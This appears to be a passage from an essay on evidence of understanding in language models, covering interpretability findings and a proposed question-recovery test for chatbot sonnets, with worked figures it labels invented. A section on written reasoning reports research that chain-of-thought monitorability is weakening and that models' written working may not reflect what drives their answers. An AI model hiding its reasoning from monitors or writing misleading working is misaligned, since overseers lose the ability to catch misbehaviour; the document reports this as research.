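When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but they found no sign of it in the computation. They also traced the longer conversation and found the same estimate and final-digit rule. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding because that method gave good predictions.

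The model worked out the answer from the numbers rather than just repeating a memorised phrase, although its explanation followed a familiar form. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out, and the feature helped it reach 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

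This weakens one of the follow-up questions from the imaginary oral exam. If a chatbot says it wrote a line of its sonnet to exclude washing machines, the explanation may be good without being true. It would still be evidence that the chatbot can explain how a definition excludes something, but poor evidence of how it wrote the poem. People are often wrong about their own methods too, though a person who describes carrying the 1 can usually do it.

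Both examples come from one small model released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. They traced a simplified stand-in that doesn't reproduce the model exactly, then checked their conclusions by intervening on the model itself. These cases show what can happen inside a language model, but not how often it happens.

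### Signs of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these are evidence of understanding, which they see as grasping connections. They distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* means connecting different descriptions of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts so that they reflect the facts, and updating them when the facts change. *Principled understanding* means finding a compact rule that replaces a collection of memorised cases. For example, a small network trained on a type of addition first memorised its examples and later switched to a general method that treats numbers as angles on a circle.

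Their main example for the middle level is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The game is hard to follow from the moves alone because each one can flip several of the opponent's discs. Othello-GPT still produced legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had removed from its training data.

To find out how, researchers trained *probes*, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from the model's state. A linear probe computes

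**w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the state and the probe learns the weights **w** and the number *b* from labelled examples. A positive result means that the fact holds, for instance that a certain square is empty. Such probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly once the researchers asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. When researchers changed the model's internal board, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

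Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's objection that a climate model contains jet streams, in the sense that a suitable program could find them in its numbers, but nobody thinks it understands them. They reply that Othello-GPT's internal board is easy to read, that its layout resembles the real board's, and that changing it changes the moves. The effect on the moves is important, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since altering the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too. The board's readability distinguishes the two cases better, because Othello-GPT appears to store the state of each square in a usable form.

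Even so, Othello has only 64 squares, and nothing about the board is hidden. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board and more on shortcuts, so a model that has a good representation may not always use it.

Other critics, whom Queloz and Beckmann call deflationists, would avoid the word "understanding" altogether. They say a language model multiplies matrices and matches patterns, and that we can describe everything it does in those terms. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the same description fits both a sound medical diagnosis and an absurd one. A doctor deciding which diagnosis to trust must ask whether the model tracked how the disease causes the symptoms or only which words tend to occur together. Queloz and Beckmann think this question brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

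They are right that the doctor needs the distinction, but a deflationist could accept it and still refuse to call either process understanding. For the robot question, the name of the process matters less than whether the editors' need for a definition affects the content of the poem. Research on the model's internals can help establish whether it does, without settling what understanding is.

### Several mechanisms for one task

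In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is a mistake to look for understanding in a single mechanism. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes left on the table and adds its own. The panels correspond to the model's layers and the notes to its features. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to deliver one verdict at the end. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement *polyphony*, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin, who wrote that Dostoevsky's novels hold many independent voices.

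By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if *sound circuitry* produces its output. Sound circuitry consists of mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject well enough to give reliable answers. The case must activate those mechanisms correctly, and they must control the output. The mechanisms can combine crude parts that are insufficient individually. For example, neither the rough estimate nor the final-digit rule could add 36 and 59 alone.

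This makes a single failure hard to interpret. The model may have no sound mechanism for the task, or it may have one that didn't become active, worked on the wrong information, was overridden by a competing one or had too little computation to finish. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which language models had to balance parentheses. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had good mechanisms for the task when they failed at it.

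In another case, a model trained on taxi routes sometimes made impossible turns, so researchers concluded that it had no accurate map of Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague have since recovered a faithful map from the model's internal state. The model made mistakes on unfamiliar routes because it lost track of where the taxi was on the map.

A single success is just as hard to interpret. A version of GPT-2, an older model, reliably judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, but it relied partly on the actors' names. Swapping in the name of an actor who usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind often reversed its judgment. Someone who saw only the original answers could have concluded that the model understood the reviews.

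Behaviour is still useful evidence despite both points. A model without a sound mechanism will fail more often than one that has it, so each failure should lower our confidence somewhat, and repeated failures on varied questions should lower it a lot. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does. An editor who wants a usable definition of "robot" needs a model with both.

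Mancoridis and colleagues take GPT-4o's mistake with the ABAB rhyme scheme as a sign that its understanding was an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind the apparent understanding, because GPT-4o could explain the rule and recognise the error. The answers alone can't show whether GPT-4o lacked a mechanism for applying the rule when it wrote, or had one that failed to control the result. If it matched "soft" to the wrong lines, its mechanism for rhyme may have been working properly.

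The two readings are closer than they seem. Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding requires a sound mechanism to control the output, and no such mechanism did when GPT-4o completed the line of the poem. By their standard, GPT-4o didn't understand what it was doing at that point, although it may have understood rhyme well enough to explain it. They disagree with Mancoridis and colleagues mainly about how much can be inferred from the failure about GPT-4o's other abilities, and Queloz and Beckmann have the better case on that question. Suppressing or strengthening GPT-4o's features for rhyme might show what went wrong, but no such study of this example seems to exist.

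### Written reasoning

Many models generate working text before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than their features. If a chatbot writes there that the editors want a definition, drops a draft line because it would also fit a dishwasher, and replaces it with one about sensing, the working text is better evidence of understanding than the finished sonnet alone.

The model's written working is incomplete evidence because a model may write down something that has little effect on its answer. GLM-5.1, for instance, often wrote that a request was impossible and went along with it anyway. An evaluator who can edit the working can test for this by intervening on words instead of features. They can delete the sentence about the definition, let the model continue, and check over several attempts whether the poem changes.

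A model may also do important reasoning that it never writes down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, partly to find out whether people can monitor them for misbehaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

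AISI tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take about six. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help.

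These researchers wanted to catch dangerous behaviour, but their results also mean that a lack of visible reasoning is now weak evidence that a model didn't reason. A model that writes a sonnet about robots without drafting it first may still have worked out what distinguishes a robot from other machines.

### An internal test of the robot prompt

Queloz and Beckmann suggest asking whether the model has sound mechanisms, whether the case activates them, whether they control the output, and over what range of cases this holds. For the prompt in which the editors want a definition written as a sonnet, researchers could look for the following.

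- **Presence.** The model should have features for what makes something a robot, such as sensing, autonomy and acting on the physical world. It should also represent a request for a definition differently from a request for praise.
- **Activation.** Those features should be active before the model commits itself to the words of a line. If only features for sonnets, steel and rhymes are active, the model is probably following the familiar form.
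- **Control.** Suppressing the features for a requested definition should turn the poem into general praise. Replacing the robot features with dishwasher features, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, should change the properties that the poem describes and not just the noun. If researchers block a planned rhyme, the model should find another way to express the same defining property.
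- **Range.** The same interventions should have similar effects when the model answers in prose, or when it answers a customs officer.

A positive result on control would be the most informative, because it would show that the question influenced the content. A negative result would be harder to interpret. When researchers suppress one mechanism, others sometimes take over, so the poem might stay the same even if the suppressed features normally contribute to it. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the mechanism behind a task found several that were each sufficient for the task and overlapped very little.

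This would also take a lot of work. A sonnet has more than a hundred words, the model does a separate computation to choose each one, and Lindsey and colleagues often learned little even from a short prompt.

No published study appears to have run such a test on a request to define a robot. The closest result is probably the couplet about the bot named Claude, but nobody had asked the model what a bot is. Researchers outside the AI companies could try the test on a model with freely downloadable weights. They would need a fairly large one, since the smallest models in the rhyme studies didn't seem to plan their lines.

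## A test an evaluator can run on the robot question

Few people can examine a model's features, but anyone with a chatbot can change a question and check whether the answer changes to suit it. The procedure proposed here does this with the editors' question, using a few hundred short texts and several patient readers. Nobody appears to have run it yet, and the results in the worked example below are invented.

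### Deciding what to measure

A test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% included any evidence of validity, and 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

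"Understanding" is a contested term too, so this test measures something narrower, sensitivity to the question, which is how much the content of a response depends on what the asker wants to know. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a definition leaves out, and this one leaves out experience and grounding in the physical world. A chatbot could pass every part of the test without ever receiving data from a camera or a motor, so Brooks could accept the result and still deny that ChatGPT understands.

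Before generating any responses, the evaluator writes down what the editors want, for example "a definition that helps our readers tell robots from other machines". Someone who reads the poems first can too easily find a definition in the ones they like. The evaluator also writes separate scoring instructions for exclusion, reason and substitution, the three marks of an answer.

For exclusion, a scorer names something the response rules out and underlines the words that exclude it. For reason, two scorers separately use the response to decide whether an alarm clock, a Roomba and a driverless truck are robots, and quote the words that settle each case. If they reach the same verdicts from the same words, the response probably gives a usable reason, even if most of Robohub's readers would disagree with them. Substitution needs a separate experiment where the evaluator changes the noun.

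### Two requests in two forms

In the main experiment, the evaluator gives the chatbot four prompts, asking it either to say what a robot is or to praise robots, in either a sonnet or a plain paragraph. The prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. The evaluator can use the prompt proposed earlier for the definition in verse, and change it for praise so that the same editors want a tribute. The paragraphs should be about 110 words long, roughly the length of a sonnet, so that prose doesn't score better just because it has more room.

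The paragraphs show what the chatbot can do without the difficulty of verse. If its prose definitions differ clearly from its prose praise, but its sonnets say much the same things whether the editors want a definition or praise, then the sonnet form is keeping it from answering the question. If the paragraphs don't differ either, the chatbot has a more general problem with the request. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from a single sonnet. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that when a benchmark requires a special output format, the format be tested separately.

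Because chatbots choose words with some randomness, the evaluator should collect perhaps 40 responses for each combination, each in a new conversation, and keep all of them. Collecting five responses to each of eight wordings of a prompt is better than sending one wording 40 times, which would show only how the chatbot reacts to that wording.

### Changing the noun

In the noun swap, the evaluator replaces "robot" in the prompt with another machine. A thermostat is a good choice because it senses and acts, as many definitions require of a robot. A chatbot that bases its answer on the question should write about temperature and a switch. One that follows the pattern of the usual robot poem might write about a thermostat that longs to feel warmth.

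The evaluator scores the swap by replacing the name of the machine in each response with "this machine" and asking judges to guess whether the original was a robot, a thermostat, a dishwasher or a driverless car. If they can't tell, the response fails the substitution test. The evaluator should also remove any rhyme that reveals the missing name.

The swap also helps with memorization. Brooks's sonnet is on the web in full, with his commentary, so a chatbot may have seen it in training. A model that reproduced it would score well on exclusion and appear to have worked out what the editors wanted. Scorers can search the responses for distinctive phrases such as "object libraries", but they would probably miss a paraphrase.

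An invented device is safer, because nobody has written about it. The evaluator might tell the chatbot that a velk is a clip that fastens to a bicycle's brake cable, measures how far the cable has stretched and tightens it overnight, and that velks are green, cost £12 and come in a tin. The editors then ask what a velk is. A good definition would include the measuring and tightening and leave out the colour, price and tin. Since the prompt supplies all the facts, this part tests how the chatbot selects content more than what it knows. As with altered questions, the evaluator needs a new device for each round of testing.

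### Recovering the question

To find out which request a response answers, the evaluator can use *question recovery*. A judge reads the response without the prompt and picks the question it answers from four:

- What is a robot?
- Why should people admire robots?
- What would a robot feel if it could?
- How will robots change people's lives?

A judge who guesses evenly will be right 25% of the time, but a judge who always picks "What is a robot?" will be right about every definition. The pile should therefore also include responses to the other three questions, and the evaluator needs to measure how often judges pick "What is a robot?" for poems that don't answer it. Only one judge's pick should count for each response, because the majority verdict of three guessing judges would be right only about 16% of the time, and 25% would no longer be the baseline.

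Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, ran a very similar test on politicians' answers. They gave 48 people the text of a speaker's answer about health care and asked whether it best fitted a question about health care, education, illegal drugs or the War on Terror. Health care was chosen by 94%. Readers will probably do worse on the robot test, because its four questions are all about the same subject.

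Hiding the question matters because people who hear a question and then a fluent answer to a similar one often don't notice the difference. Rogers and Norton also showed people a mock debate in which the moderator asked about illegal drugs and the speaker gave the same answer about health care. Afterwards, 39% remembered what the moderator had asked, compared with 88% when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. In another experiment, some viewers saw the speaker answer the right question in the same words, but with pauses and "um"s. They rated him 2.78 on a six-point scale of trust, liking, honesty and ability, while viewers who saw him fluently answer the wrong question rated him 3.24. The scorers who look for the three marks do need the question, and they should keep it in view while they read.

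Software developers use an automated relative of question recovery. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, had a language model read an answer and generate *n* questions that it might be answering. They then compared each generated question *qᵢ* with the real question *q*:

relevance = (1/*n*) × [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)]

Here "sim" measures how close two questions are in meaning, using lists of numbers that represent them. The developers tested the method on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages, each with a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. It matched the human annotators' choice of the more relevant answer 78% of the time. When ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10, its scores matched their choice only 52% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other in about 90% of cases.

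A later check of such a metric was less informative. *ragR* (2026) compared a software package's relevance scores with two people's ratings. The scores matched the human ratings for 90% of the answers about an anatomy textbook and 80% of those about a policy brief. But both people had rated all 60 answers fully relevant, so the comparison couldn't show whether the metric would recognise an irrelevant answer.

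Copied words can also make the question too easy to reconstruct. In *Cycle-Consistent Search*, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to search the web by rewarding searches from which another model could reconstruct the user's question. A search query often repeats the question's own words, so the other model could reconstruct the question even if the search had found nothing useful. When An and colleagues hid the names in the queries, the trained model's average score on seven question sets rose from 0.545 to 0.606. *SCORE* (2026) similarly masks topic words in an answer before a model reconstructs the question.

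The evaluator should delete titles and any line that only repeats the request, such as "You ask me what a robot is, dear friend". Human judges suit this test better than a similarity score, because a question about what a robot is and one about why people should admire robots share most of their words.

### A worked example

Suppose judges pick "What is a robot?" for the following numbers of responses. These figures are invented.

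| Form | Chatbot asked to say what a robot is | Chatbot asked to praise robots |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 38 of 40 (95%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Sonnet | 26 of 40 (65%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The choice of request makes a difference of 85 percentage points in prose and 40 points in sonnets. The sonnet form therefore reduces the effect of the question by 45 points (95% confidence interval about 22 to 68) but does not eliminate it.

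For the 26 recovered sonnets alone, the evaluator can get an interval by adding two successes and two failures to the results, a standard correction for small samples:

28/44 ± 1.96 × √(0.636 × 0.364 / 44) = 0.64 ± 0.14

The interval runs from 49% to 78%, well above 25%. It assumes that the responses are independent, which isn't quite true if they come from eight wordings. The evaluator could allow for this by resampling whole wordings instead of single responses, though eight is a small number for that method.

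The evaluator can also estimate a likelihood ratio, but needs two more sets of poems to do so. One consists of sonnets known to ignore the question. A chatbot that overlooks the editors' question would presumably write much the same poem as when somebody simply asks for a sonnet about robots, so the evaluator collects 40 of those. The other consists of sonnets known to answer it. Robot engineers could take another 40 chatbot sonnets and revise each one until it gives the editors a usable definition. Suppose judges pick "What is a robot?" for 8 of the first set and 34 of the second. The likelihood ratio for a recovered sonnet is then:

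(34/40) / (8/40) = 0.85 / 0.20 = 4.25

If the evaluator began with even odds that a particular sonnet was an answer to the question, recovery raises the probability to 81%. A failure has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19 and lowers the probability to 16%. The ratio of 4.25 for recovery is far better than the 1.04 in the earlier example of a chatbot's fluency, but it is imprecise because each set has only 40 poems. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 8.

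It would be a mistake to divide the chatbot's 65% by the 20% and call the result the likelihood ratio for an answer. Some of the chatbot's 40 sonnets may answer the question and others may not, and the evaluator is trying to find out how many do. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this kind of problem. Let *p* be the share of responses that pass a test, *q*₁ the share of good responses that it passes (its *sensitivity*) and *q*₀ the share of bad responses that it fails (its *specificity*). The estimated share of good responses is:

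θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) = (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.69

So about 69% of the chatbot's sonnets answer the question. By Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% interval is 42% to 96%, because all three rates are uncertain. An evaluator would need many more poems to compare two good chatbots.

### Tests that passed for the same reason

Suppose the scorers also check every sonnet for exclusion, and this test has the same likelihood ratio, 4.25. An evaluator who started from even odds and multiplied the two ratios would get about 18 and conclude that a sonnet passing both tests had a 95% chance of being an answer. This is correct only if the two tests' results are independent among the sonnets that are answers and also among those that aren't.

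They probably aren't. A line such as "No beast, but a machine that men designed" rules something out, and it also sounds like part of a definition. It might earn a poem both passes even if the rest was about longing. The correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by the ratio for the second test among poems that have already passed the first:

[P(T₁ | A) / P(T₁ | not A)] × [P(T₂ | T₁, A) / P(T₂ | T₁, not A)]

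Here A means that the poem answers the question, and T₁ and T₂ mean that it passes the first and second tests. The evaluator can count the poems that pass both. Suppose 33 of the engineers' 40 sonnets do, along with 7 of the 40 poems that ignore the question. The combined ratio is 33/7 = 4.7, which raises a 50% probability that a poem answers the question to 82%. Recovery alone raises it to 81%, so the second test adds almost nothing.

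The noun swap is likely to add more, since a line that merely sounds like a definition won't help a judge tell a robot from a thermostat. Agreement between tests still helps check validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of one ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and be distinguishable from measures of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). For the robot test, checking discriminant validity means also scoring each sonnet's metre and rhyme. If the poems with the best verse nearly always score highest on recovery, the test may be measuring poetic skill.

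### Choosing and checking the judges

The judges shouldn't know who or what wrote a response, and the evaluator should mix all the texts and present them in one typeface. Blind scoring removes prejudice against machines but not the bias towards confident, well-organised writing, so judges should record specific properties instead of an overall impression. Judges will still know when they are reading a sonnet, so the evaluator includes the engineers' sonnets partly to measure how often judges miss a definition because it is in verse.

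Two judges should read at least some of the same responses, and the evaluator should report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. *Cohen's kappa* corrects it for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two scorers agree on 85% of the sonnets, kappa depends on how often each finds a usable reason. If each finds one in half the sonnets, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each finds one in 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.17, because they could agree that often by saying yes to nearly everything. Including poems that ignore the question makes scorers who do this easier to detect.

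Research on political interviews suggests that scorers will disagree most about ambivalent answers. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) describe how three trained annotators sorted US presidents' replies into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent ones. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 when distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.65 to 0.71 when one of the categories was "ambivalent". Many robot sonnets will be ambivalent, with a definition in one quatrain and admiration in the rest.

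The same project was a competition for automated judges. The best one scored 0.89 on the three categories, where 1 is perfect. It first identified which of nine types a reply belonged to, such as a partial answer or a deflection, and derived the category from that rather than judging clarity directly. This supports scoring exclusion, reason and substitution separately instead of asking a judge whether the poem answers the question, though the best score for identifying the nine types was only 0.68.

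A language model can judge thousands of sonnets cheaply, but the evaluator must first compare its verdicts with people's. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model judge accepts 90% of good responses but also 30% of bad ones. If half of a chatbot's sonnets answered the question, this judge would accept 60% of all the sonnets. The formula for θ corrects the error, but only if people have labelled enough responses to estimate the two rates. For another case with the same rates, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled responses would be needed to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, even if the model judged an unlimited number.

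An evaluator needs to check the model judge separately on sonnets and on prose. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, it scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. Fiedler found that using one correction for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. The robot test has the same weakness if the judge marks prose accurately and verse badly, because part of the 45-point loss in the example might then come from the judge.

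### Reading the failures

The judges in the example didn't pick "What is a robot?" for 14 of the sonnets meant to define one. Bean and colleagues recommend examining such failures to see whether they reflect the ability being tested or something else. A sonnet that defines a robot by its work, for example, might have led a judge to pick the question about changing people's lives. That would be a fault in the four options. The evaluator should then rewrite the options and collect new responses, because fitting the options to the old poems would make the test too easy.

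In other failures, the chatbot will write a poem about steel and longing that doesn't define a robot. The evaluator can then ask the follow-up questions in those conversations. If the chatbot now gives a good definition, it probably lost track of the question while writing the sonnet, and the editors could get what they wanted by asking again. A chatbot that defends the longing as a definition has a more serious problem, and its paragraphs are worth rechecking even if the judges recovered nearly all of them.
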